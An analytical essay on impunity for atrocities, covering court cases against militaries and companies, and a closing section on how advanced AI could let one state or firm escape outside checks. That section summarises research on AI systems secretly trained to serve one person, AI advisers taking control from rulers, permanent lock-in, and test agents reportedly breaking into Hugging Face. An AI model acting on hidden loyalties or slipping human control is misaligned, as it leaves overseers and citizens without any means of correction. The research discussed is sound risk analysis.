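National courts, legislatures and the press protect foreigners much less than citizens. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Alexander Downes studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that governments targeted civilians mainly when a war became a costly stalemate or when they wanted to annex land. In wars of attrition, democracies were, if anything, more likely than other governments to do this, perhaps because voters wanted to save their own soldiers. There were few such wars, and a handful of large ones, especially the world wars, strongly influence the result.

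In *What Stops the Torture?* (2010), Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore studied when governments stop torturing. A state that tortured in one year had a 93 per cent chance of doing so in the next. Elections and a free press made stopping considerably more likely, but only once violent opposition had ended. Governments with more veto points (institutions that must agree to a change) were less likely to stop. Divided power makes any policy harder to change, including a bad one, which fits the Yemen votes.

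### Late, and mostly against juniors

| Abuse | Most senior person convicted | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| My Lai, 1968 | Lieutenant | About three years, mostly house arrest |
| Murder of Elza Kungaeva, Chechnya, 2000 | Colonel | Almost nine years |
| CIA secret prisons, from 2002 | Nobody | – |
| Death of Baha Mousa, 2003 | Corporal | Sentenced to one year |
| Abu Ghraib, 2003 | Staff sergeant | About three years |
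| SAS raids in Afghanistan, 2010–13 | Nobody so far | – |

Critics who call these checks slow and unfair to junior personnel are right about punishment. Courts convict the people who did the killing or beating rather than those who made the policy. The Russian colonel fits this pattern despite his rank, because he killed his victim himself. Senior officials can rely on lawyers' opinions, and they often decide what investigators may see.

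The critics are less convincing about the CIA's torture and secret detention policies. A newspaper published the agency's legal justification for torture in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it within weeks. The Washington Post revealed the secret prisons in 2005, and Congress banned cruel treatment that December. The Supreme Court decided *Hamdan* six months later, and Obama ordered the prisons closed in January 2009. The ICC's prosecutor did not ask to investigate until 2017. Nothing outside the United States could have ended the programme by then, although European governments' embarrassment at hosting the prisons probably helped end it.

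There is also some evidence that exposure changes how armies behave later. After My Lai, the Pentagon ordered troops to report suspected war crimes and gave military lawyers a bigger role in planning operations. In 1968 Thompson's complaint went up the chain of command and ended in Henderson's false report. In 2004 Darby took his disc straight to criminal investigators, who acted on it within a day. But Darby also had photographs, which Thompson did not, so the new rules may explain only part of the difference.

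## Companies that take part in atrocities

Some of the interrogators at Abu Ghraib worked for CACI, an American company with a government contract. Prosecutors never charged any of them, so former prisoners sued the company in 2008. In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring to torture and mistreat three men and awarded each of them $14 million, most of it as punishment, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). CACI denied responsibility. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, then threw it out on 28 August. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had meanwhile ruled for another company, Cisco, and abolished the kind of claim the men had won on.

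### What the law leaves out

The ICC can try a company's directors but not the company. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the Rome Statute, but the criminal law of many countries did not cover them, and the proposal failed. Most human rights treaties bind only states, which are supposed to control the companies on their territory. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles address companies directly but are not binding.

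Company law adds another obstacle. A multinational is usually a group of legally separate companies, and a parent is not normally responsible for what its subsidiary does. Victims can sue the subsidiary, but it may have few assets, and they often have to sue in a country whose government took part in the crime. To hold the parent responsible, they have to prove that it was itself involved, which is possible if there is evidence of its decisions. The French cement company Lafarge ran a plant in Syria through a subsidiary, but a Paris court convicted the parent in April 2026 after finding that its chief executive had approved doing business with terrorist groups.

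### The German industrialists

American military courts at Nuremberg tried 41 industrialists in 1947 and 1948, after the four-power tribunal had tried Germany's political leaders. These courts could not try companies, so the defendants were managers.

| Company | Tried | Convicted | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flick (coal and steel) | 6 | 3 | 7 years |
| IG Farben (chemicals) | 23 | 13 | 8 years |
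| Krupp (steel and arms) | 12 | 11 | 12 years and the loss of all property |

Prosecutors charged managers of Flick, IG Farben and Krupp with using forced labour and plundering occupied countries. They also charged managers of IG Farben and Krupp with planning aggressive war, but the judges acquitted them all of that charge. Many defendants argued that the Nazi government had forced them to take the workers. The judges in the Flick case mostly accepted this defence, except where managers had actively sought more prisoners. The judges in the Krupp case found that the company had been eager to use forced labour.

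IG Farben built a factory beside Auschwitz and worked thousands of the camp's prisoners to death. It also owned a large share of the company that controlled sales of Zyklon B, the pesticide used in the gas chambers. The judges who tried its managers after the war acquitted them over the gas because the evidence did not show that they knew what the SS was doing with it. Two years earlier, a British military court in Hamburg had sentenced to death Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy, because it found that both men knew how the SS was using the gas.

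All the convicted industrialists were free within about four years of the last judgment. John McCloy, the American high commissioner in West Germany, released Alfried Krupp in early 1951 and returned his property. The Korean War had begun the previous summer, and Washington wanted West Germany to rearm. McCloy denied any political motive and said that no other defendant had lost his property. The second point was a fair objection to the confiscation, but it doesn't explain why he also released Krupp six years early. In 1956 Fritz ter Meer, who had been convicted of plunder and of using slave labour at Auschwitz, became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of IG Farben's successors.

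### Knowledge or purpose

Companies seldom do the killing themselves, so most cases against them are about complicity. An accomplice gives help that has a substantial effect on someone else's crime. Lawyers disagree about whether the accomplice must want to bring the crime about or only know that the help will contribute to it. Knowledge was enough in Charles Taylor's case, but the Rome Statute seems to require both.

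Courts disagree about whether a company must intend to help commit an atrocity to be complicit, or need only know that it is helping. In 2009 an appeals court in New York required intent and dismissed a case against Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company accused of helping Sudan's government drive people from its oilfields. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court in California, held that knowledge was enough. France's highest court ruled similarly in the Lafarge case in 2021, holding that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity even if it only wants to carry on trading. Dutch judges convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein the raw material for mustard gas, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because they could not establish that he knew of any genocidal intent.

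A purpose test would excuse almost every company, because companies act for profit, as Tesch did when he sold gas. But a test of knowledge alone could criminalize anyone who sells grain to a country with a murderous government, and suppliers might then stop supplying its civilians. Requiring a substantial effect on the crime would exclude most such cases, since poison gas contributes to mass killing in a way that grain does not. Money is harder to judge because a government can spend it on either gas or grain.

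### The rise and fall of the Alien Tort Statute

For decades, the United States was the main place to sue companies over atrocities. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over lawsuits by foreigners for wrongs that violate "the law of nations". It was almost unused until 1980, when an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a police officer for torture. Lawyers later used it to sue companies. In 2004, in *Sosa*, the Supreme Court left room for a few new claims based on clear and widely accepted international rules, but it later rejected every such claim that reached it.

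| Case | What the plaintiffs alleged | What the ruling excluded |
|---|---|---|
| *Kiobel*, 2013 | Shell companies helped Nigeria's military rulers attack the Ogoni people | Claims about violations outside the United States, unless closely tied to it |
| *Jesner*, 2018 | Arab Bank, based in Jordan, moved money for terrorist groups | Claims against foreign companies |
| *Nestlé*, 2021 | Nestlé USA and Cargill aided child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast | Claims linked to the United States only by general corporate activity |
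| *Cisco*, 2026 | Cisco built technology for persecution in China | All claims based on modern human rights law |

The companies denied the allegations. In Cisco's case, the plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. They alleged that engineers in California had designed parts of the Golden Shield, a Chinese surveillance system, to identify Falun Gong believers from their internet use, and that the police used this information to arrest and torture them. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco claimed its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. No court has tested the allegations at trial, because Cisco had the case dismissed first.

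On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that only Congress can create a right to sue over violations of international law, and that such lawsuits always risk interfering with foreign policy. She made an exception only for the offences that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. By a wider majority, the justices also held that a 1991 law against torturers does not cover people who merely help them.

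The argument about Congress is respectable, since the statute grants jurisdiction without specifying who may sue for what. The foreign policy argument was weak in this case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the American government had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that China had not filed an objection. The American government did intervene on Cisco's side. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the government's warnings "vastly overblown" in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cisco’s Real Stakes*, and noted that the United States had promoted the same kind of liability at the courts for Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone.

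The US government had also stepped in to help ExxonMobil. In 2002 the State Department told a judge that a lawsuit over alleged abuses by Indonesian soldiers who guarded the company's gas field in Aceh could seriously harm American interests. The company, which denied wrongdoing, settled only in 2023.

Few plaintiffs won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute. Its value lay in settlements, such as the $15.5 million that Shell paid in 2009, without admitting liability, to relatives of executed Nigerian activists and other plaintiffs. Companies no longer need to fear a trial under the statute. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists other routes victims may try, including state law, foreign law and federal laws on terrorism and trafficking. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are already trying state law. In September they argued that federal courts can still hear their claims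 of assault, battery and false imprisonment, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026).

### Cases that have produced penalties

| Company | Accused of helping | Criminal penalties | Awarded to victims at trial | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiquita | Paramilitaries in Colombia | $25 million (2007) | $38.3 million (2024) | Appeal argued in January 2026 |
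| BNP Paribas | Sudan's government | About $8.9 billion (2014, also for Iran and Cuba) | $20.75 million (2025) | On appeal |
| Lafarge | Islamic State and two other armed groups in Syria | About $778 million (United States, 2022); €5.7 million (France, 2026) | Nothing | French verdict on appeal |
| Lundin Oil | Sudan's army and allied militias | None so far | Nothing | Judgment on two executives expected in late December 2026 |

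Chiquita, the American banana company, admitted in 2007 that it had paid $1.7 million to the AUC, a right-wing paramilitary group that massacred civilians. It told the Justice Department about the payments in 2003 and kept making them for months after hearing that they were illegal. In 2024, a jury found the company liable for the deaths of eight men. *Chiquita Found Liable Colombia Paramilitary Killings* (National Security Archive, 2024) notes that Chiquita had never before had to answer to the AUC's victims. The company says it paid under duress to protect its operations (Michigan Public, 2024).

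The families could still win after *Kiobel* because they relied on Colombian law, which American courts can apply. This is now the weak point of the verdict, because the trial judge had to fill gaps when applying that law. At the appeal hearing, two judges worried that the jury's instructions might have filled them with federal rules instead of Florida's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026). In *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026), Freshfields took their questions as a sign that they might overturn the verdict.

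**BNP Paribas.** The French bank pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving billions of dollars through the American financial system for Sudan and other countries under US sanctions. Congress later sent part of the penalty to American victims of terrorism. Sudanese refugees sued the bank in New York, and in October 2025 a jury found that it had helped Sudan's government commit abuses between 1997 and 2011. Hon (2026) explains in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* that the three plaintiffs were a sample from a much larger group. If the verdict stands, the bank could face thousands more claims.

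The trial judge applied Swiss law because much of the business had gone through the bank's Geneva office. BNP Paribas' *Sudan Litigation* (2025) responds that Swiss and European sanctions banned arms deals but allowed trade in goods such as cotton, oil and grain, and that the bank never handled payments for weapons. The bank also says the judge misread Swiss law and kept the jury from hearing that the transactions were legal. The Swiss government agrees with the bank about Swiss law, and the American government, which prosecuted the bank in 2014, now supports its appeal too. American judges must take a foreign government's reading of its own law seriously but do not have to accept it. BNP Paribas (2026) expressed confidence on 30 August, while it was still preparing its final written arguments.

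**Lafarge** kept its Syrian plant open after other French firms had left and paid nearly €5.6 million to three armed groups. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to supporting terrorists. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that a Paris court rejected the company's defence that the groups had extorted the money. The judges found that Lafarge could have closed the plant, and that its payments had bought passes for its trucks and even hindered Turkish competitors. They sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison, starting immediately. The court fined Lafarge the maximum for financing terrorism, €1.125 million, which was about a fifth of what the company had paid the groups. A further fine for breaking sanctions brought the total to €5.7 million.

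About 190 former Syrian employees asked to join the case. Some told the court about kidnappings, and about being threatened with dismissal if they did not cross the checkpoints to get to work. The court held that financing terrorism harms the public rather than individuals, so they received nothing. Lafarge, Lafont and seven other defendants have appealed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria*, 2026). A separate investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity could give victims another chance, and that offence is much closer to what the company is accused of helping Islamic State do.

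### Lundin and the cost of a long trial

In the longest trial in Swedish history, prosecutors say that Ian Lundin, the chairman of Lundin Oil, and Alex Schneiter, a senior manager, asked Sudan's government between 1999 and 2003 to make the army responsible for security in an area where they wanted to drill. They allegedly knew that the army would have to seize the area by force. Soldiers and militias bombed villages, killed civilians and burned homes. When the trial began in 2023, Lundin said the accusations were false, ThePrint reported.

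Sweden's government helped this case proceed by allowing prosecutors to charge Schneiter in 2018. They needed its permission because he is Swiss and the charges concern acts abroad. He argued that Swedish courts lacked jurisdiction over him, but the country's Supreme Court rejected this in November 2022. Prosecutors have asked for prison sentences for both men (*Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*), and the hearings ended in May 2026 (*Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs*).

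If the judges acquit both men, the defence will ask the Swedish state for 819 million kronor (about €75 million) in legal costs. Few governments would risk that much to prosecute killings in another country, especially after an investigation that began in 2010.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Facebook was practically the whole internet for many people in Myanmar, and soldiers and nationalist monks used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya. The company neither paid nor armed anyone there, but UN investigators criticised its response as slow and ineffective. In August 2018, a year after the massacres, Facebook removed the account of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. That November it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

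In December 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Facebook, now called Meta, in California for more than $150 billion. They argued that its algorithms had promoted hateful posts because such posts kept users on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case because they had sued too late. Another obstacle is Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Refugees had also asked the company for $1 million for education in the camps in Bangladesh, but it replied that it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

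The Rwanda tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM, over broadcasts that called for the killing of Tutsi. By contrast, nobody has shown that Facebook's managers wanted the violence, so a claim that they ignored warnings and designed a dangerous product fits negligence better than complicity in genocide.

### Are companies easier to reach than states?

Companies are easier to punish than great powers because they own property in many countries, need banks, and have neither a veto nor a head of state's immunity. BNP Paribas could not have survived as a global bank without access to dollars, which gave American prosecutors leverage over it. The bank paid $8.9 billion, and no international court has made a permanent member of the UN Security Council pay anything close to that for atrocities. Nor has one imprisoned a permanent member's senior official, as the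 Paris court did with Bruno Lafont, Lafarge's former chief executive.

This leverage depends on a strong state wanting to use it. American prosecutors punished Chiquita, BNP Paribas and Lafarge for dealing with groups or governments that Washington had listed as enemies, not for complicity in killing. The laws they enforced protect American foreign policy, so most of the money went to the government. Selling networking equipment to the Chinese police did not break those laws, at least on the facts alleged against Cisco, and CACI was working for the United States. Sherman cites an Associated Press investigation that found both Republican and Democratic administrations had encouraged American companies to help build China's surveillance system.

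Driving out a company that courts and investors can reach may bring in one beyond their reach. Talisman sold its Sudanese oilfields to an Indian state company in 2003 after a campaign by activists and threats from Congress. Lundin sold its main Sudanese concession to Malaysia's state oil company the same year. The pumping continued under owners who had much less to fear from American shareholders or Swedish prosecutors.

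Individual traders can also escape punishment. Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch timber dealer, supplied arms to Charles Taylor's government in Liberia. A Dutch appeal court sentenced him to 19 years in 2017 for complicity in war crimes, but he was living in South Africa, whose courts refused to extradite him.

### Two treaties that would close part of the gap

The African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol in 2014 to give a planned African court power to try companies as well as people for atrocity crimes. Prosecutors could prove a company's intent from its policy, and its knowledge from what its staff collectively knew, without having to find a guilty director or an employee who had the whole picture. This would suit cases like Lafarge's, in which many people handled small parts of a decision. But the protocol also gives serving heads of state and other senior officials immunity, so the court could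 try a company for helping a serving president but could not try the president. The protocol needs 15 ratifications to take effect and has far fewer.

In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. The drafts would oblige states to make companies legally liable for abuses, including some committed by businesses those companies control, and would let victims sue either where the harm happened or where the company is based. That would help people like the Falun Gong plaintiffs, but the treaty would create no international court, so it would still rely on judges in the company's home country. China and Russia voted for the negotiations, which were to cover multinationals but not purely local businesses. The United States, the United Kingdom and France, home to many of the multinationals that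 victims have sued, voted against.

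## What follows if AI lets one state or firm outmatch every coalition

Other governments could put pressure on BNP Paribas because it needed dollars, on Nigeria because it needed Washington's goodwill, and on Indonesia in 1999 because it needed foreign loans. Some researchers think advanced AI could free a single state, or even a single company, from this kind of dependence. No state or company is in that position today, so the argument relies on history, some arithmetic and guesses about future technology.

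### When the threat of punishment works

A government that is considering a massacre expects some gain from it, G, such as keeping a rebellious province. Let p be the chance that some coalition of states can act against it and will do so, and let C be the cost that coalition can impose through sanctions, arrests or war. The threat deters the government if

p × C > G

If a government would gain 10 units from an atrocity but lose 100 if others acted against it, it will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of such action is above 10 per cent.

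Great powers have mostly protected their clients by making action against them less likely, as Russia did with its vetoes for Syria and Ford did with his assurance to Suharto. Neither the vetoes nor the assurance made the client stronger. Indonesia still depended on Washington, which could hurt it by withdrawing support, as it did in 1999.

A state that outmatched every coalition would also lower C, the most that others could inflict on it. If C fell from 100 to 20, the chance of action would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter the same massacre. If C fell to 8, which is less than the gain from the massacre, even certain punishment would not deter it. The chance of action would probably fall too, since few governments would join a coalition that was bound to lose.

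This simple condition assumes that leaders are calculating and leaves out ideology, guilt and error. It also leaves out how a ruler's position can change over time. Courts detained Charles Taylor, Hissène Habré and Rodrigo Duterte only after they had left office, so a ruler who is safe today still has to consider what might happen after losing power.

### How one country could get ahead

Suppose a state produces 25 per cent of world output, so its economy is a third the size of everyone else's combined. If it grows by 30 per cent a year and the others by 3 per cent, that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The state passes half of world output once the ratio has tripled, which takes ln 3 / ln(1.30/1.03), or about 4.7 years. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

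| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Time until the leader passes half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 years |
| 30% | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 20% | 13.7 years |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 years |
| 30% | 3% for two years, then 30% | Never; it stays at about 35% |

No large country has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent. The fourth row is closer to conventional forecasts, such as a RAND model in which AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares nine estimates, and in the sceptical ones the future barely differs from the present.

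The argument for much faster growth assumes that AI and robots can do nearly all human work. A country could then use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and so on. In a simple model from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, so an economy twice as large as another grows twice as fast, and a small lead keeps widening. The article acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

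Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. If everyone else formed a bloc, the leader could pull away only if it produced more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But Britain started from a very small share and peaked at roughly a tenth, so its rise is weak evidence about a country that already produces a quarter of world output.

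Copying by other countries is a bigger obstacle. American AI systems would be most profitable if they also worked for foreign companies. They might show workers in German factories how to build better robots, for example, and Germany would then have those robots. To stay ahead, Washington would have to stop American companies from making such sales. Forethought considers this possible only with a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power in a coup, or by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

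The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) names "American AI dominance" as the administration's aim, but the administration plans to achieve this partly by exporting the technology, which would help other countries catch up. The United States also lacks a secure lead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones.

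Supply chains also give smaller states some leverage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, finds that the earlier the stage in producing AI models, the fewer companies control it. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. A leading state or firm that depended on such suppliers could not ignore their governments, although it would have strong reason to replace those suppliers.

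A state that produced more than half of world output could still be punished. All other countries combined would have a smaller economy, but they could still stop trading with it, and some would still have nuclear weapons. Poorer countries could fall far behind without anyone planning it. In a model by Coefficient Giving, a delay in adopting AI leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. If that happened, the countries where most recent atrocities took place would be even less able to resist a powerful neighbour or patron.

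### The people a government needs

A government that no foreign coalition could defeat would still need people at home to carry out its orders. People in such roles have sometimes refused or spoken out, as Wang Yongzhi did in Xinjiang and Joseph Darby did at Abu Ghraib. Bashar al-Assad fell once most of his soldiers stopped fighting for him.

| Check | Whose cooperation the government needs | What AI could change |
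|---|---|---|
| Refusing to shoot | Soldiers and police | Autonomous weapons could do the killing |
| Refusing to administer | Officials | AI could draw up lists and run camps |
| Withholding work or taxes | Workers and taxpayers | AI companies could supply most of the revenue |
| Leaking evidence | Insiders | Fewer people would know what was happening |
| Court rulings and laws | Officials who obey them | A ruler could use AI to bypass those officials |
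| Sanctions and arms embargoes | Foreign suppliers | A self-sufficient state would need fewer imports |
| Foreign military force | Nobody at home | Only an overwhelming military lead would remove this |

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and administrators. They compare a state run by AI with countries whose governments live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Norway, however, remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to police the country and run its ministries, and a heavily automated government might not need its citizens for that work.

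The authors think this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments that keep people in these jobs may fall behind rivals that automate them, so each has a reason to automate too. The authors fear that even rulers might eventually lose control to the AI systems that advise them and carry out their decisions.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that AI could make coups easier because plotters would no longer need many human supporters. A head of state could order the military to use AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him, and the army might buy them without detecting their hidden loyalty. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or hack its opponents. A ruler who took power in these ways would have less to fear from the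 people who usually stop or report atrocities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and his co-authors treat people as onlookers, describing how each change reinforces the next but leaving out the resistance it would provoke. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. Skilled professionals may also be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He adds that Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions, so AI will not change them in the same way or at the same speed.

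He is right that people will resist, but his examples also show why timing matters. The writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. The British government used thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and it had to trust those soldiers to obey. Workers whom AI has already replaced have little to gain by striking, and protesters cannot win over an automated police force. Differences between countries make it unlikely that people everywhere will lose influence at once, but uneven adoption could also let one country pull ahead of the rest.

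A ruler would take a risk by replacing people with AI. Developers still cannot ensure that AI systems act as intended, and a ruler who has dismissed his human army cannot call on it if the automated one misbehaves. A cautious dictator might therefore keep many people in place, but an ambitious one, or one who feared a coup by his generals, might replace them anyway.

### Rule that does not end

Dictators die, their successors change course, and foreign armies or rebels overthrow regimes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI could remove most of these causes of change. A regime could store an exact digital record of its goals, keep many copies, and use AI systems to enforce those goals long after its founder's death. They call this lock-in and think it could last for millions of years if no outside power was strong enough to interfere, which an overwhelming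 lead would ensure.

Forethought adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the sun's energy, only about a billionth of which reaches the earth. The country would still have far more resources than anyone else after others had copied its technology. Other countries might try to stop it, and nobody knows when such a project will be feasible.

Permanent rule secured by AI would matter for accountability because courts have mostly tried leaders only after they lost power. Habré's victims eventually got their trial, but waiting would not help the victims of a regime that could not fall.

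The worst outcomes depend on who is in charge. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe a sadistic dictator who uses advanced AI to control the world and has "nobody left" to restrain him. This is an example of a suffering risk, the possibility of suffering on a far larger scale than anything so far. Their case rests partly on the personalities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and they admit that the evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who killed millions, and ideology or political chaos may explain more than personality. Still, rulers can commit atrocities without being sadistic. Most of the governments that great powers protected killed people to win wars, hold territory or destroy political opponents.

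### Could a company escape?

AI companies are still within the reach of governments. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate. The case shows that a state can take one of the most powerful AI developers to court, though it does not concern atrocities. OpenAI has offices, staff and bank accounts that an American judge can reach.

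The federal government has relied more on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. The commitments are voluntary, so they will restrain a company only as long as it wants good relations with the government or fears binding rules.

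Forethought also considers whether a company could outgrow the whole world. It would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would have to use it to build more factories, robots and other physical capital than everyone else owned. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would need to double it nine times to overtake the rest of the world, which would take nine months if it doubled every month. The article first estimated that each doubling would take about a year once AI could do all human work, so the company would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. A later note says that faster doubling now seems more plausible, because the company's AI might have improved much further by then.

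While gaining this power, a company would have to keep its own government from stepping in. Governments can seize data centres, break up monopolies and arrest executives, and they would have strong security reasons to do so. To prevent this, the company would have to acquire enough force to protect its property or make punishment too damaging for the government, for example by running the government's own computer systems.

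The first of these is more likely, and the company would not have to outgrow anyone. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a few companies' control of chips, cloud services and AI models already creates dependencies that governments struggle to escape. It suggests that existing EU laws on data, competition and AI could partly remedy this if regulators apply them together and people can challenge decisions or change providers. But a government that relies on one company for its defence may not want to enforce such laws against it. That government would then be something like the company's patron, and American support for Cisco in the Supreme Court shows how much a patron can help.

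### Reasons to doubt the argument

The fact that powerful states have escaped punishment does not show that a more powerful one would commit atrocities. The record of impunity includes only cases where atrocities occurred, so it cannot show how often protected governments chose not to commit them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power to explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. The record of impunity helps explain why correction fails, but it is much less useful for explaining how power becomes harmful.

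The period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, is a partial test of how a dominant state would behave. The United States did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, though even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, suggested a preventive attack (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*). American restraint is encouraging, but the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. A state with a complete lead would not face such retaliation.

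Weakness does not prevent atrocities either. Islamic State had no great power to protect it, and by late 2014 a large coalition was bombing it. It still massacred and enslaved Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq, which UN investigators called genocide. Its leaders expected and even welcomed a war with most of the world, so the threat of punishment did not deter them. But its enemies could end its rule, and by March 2019 they had taken all its territory. Overwhelming power would matter most here, because nobody could stop a perpetrator who had it.

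Nuclear weapons already deter any coalition from invading Russia or China to protect Chechens or Uyghurs, so an AI lead would barely change these groups' chances of rescue by a foreign army. The people with most to lose are those whom someone can still protect, including citizens of countries without nuclear weapons and people in any country where soldiers and officials might refuse an order.

It is also uncertain whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. An attacker would have to be almost sure of destroying or intercepting a rival's weapons, including those on submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might help to find submarines and mobile launchers or improve missile defences. Patell and Guest (2026) are more doubtful in *Demonstrating Restraint*, because several difficult technologies would all have to work. But even a state that could not disable its rivals' nuclear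 weapons might use its lead in AI to overpower most other countries, which have none.

AI could also help investigators search huge archives, such as those in Britain's Afghanistan inquiry, and compare thousands of videos or satellite images. This makes crimes harder to hide, though governments will be able to dismiss genuine footage as fake. Better evidence would mainly help with the first of the six steps from evidence to prison. In Gaza, Sudan and Myanmar, investigators already had plenty of evidence, and the cases stalled at later steps.

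### Stopping a lead before it exists

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that seems about to win control of the most powerful AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or software. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. An underground data centre would be safer from missiles, but it could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. States that expect such sabotage might decide not to seek control.

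*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that this could become normal if sabotage is easy enough, and notes that countries have often sabotaged their rivals' military technology. But rivals would have to recognise the dangerous project in time, and a state already well ahead might use its AI to keep hackers out. Rivals could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and start a war.

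Even if sabotage worked, it would preserve a balance among a few great powers. That is better than rule by one of them, but great powers and their clients have escaped punishment under such a balance since 1945. China and the United States could each stop the other from getting too far ahead while both continued to protect governments that kill civilians.

Other proposals would avoid a race by having governments agree to pause AI development or build the most advanced systems together. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that nobody could check whether a rival was cheating. A joint project would need governments to agree on who controls it, and the strongest might insist on a veto, as they did in 1945.

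A leading state's allies have their own reason to keep it from outmatching everyone else. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Countries that help Washington or Beijing outgrow everyone else could likewise be excluded next. They might therefore demand guarantees while their help is still needed, though a shared ideology or fear of the other side could persuade them to help without any.

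### Binding the leader in advance

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that fear does not drive them to attack first. But a promise made now would have to hold after the balance of power had changed, when the United States might lose little by breaking it. American leaders could also change, or want more once they could have it.

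They compare several ways to make such a promise believable:

- **Public pledges** put a government's reputation at stake. But a dominant state might not care what others thought, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an enemy.
- **Money spent up front** proves little, because an aggressive state would gladly pay it to avoid an attack while it prepared to dominate everyone.
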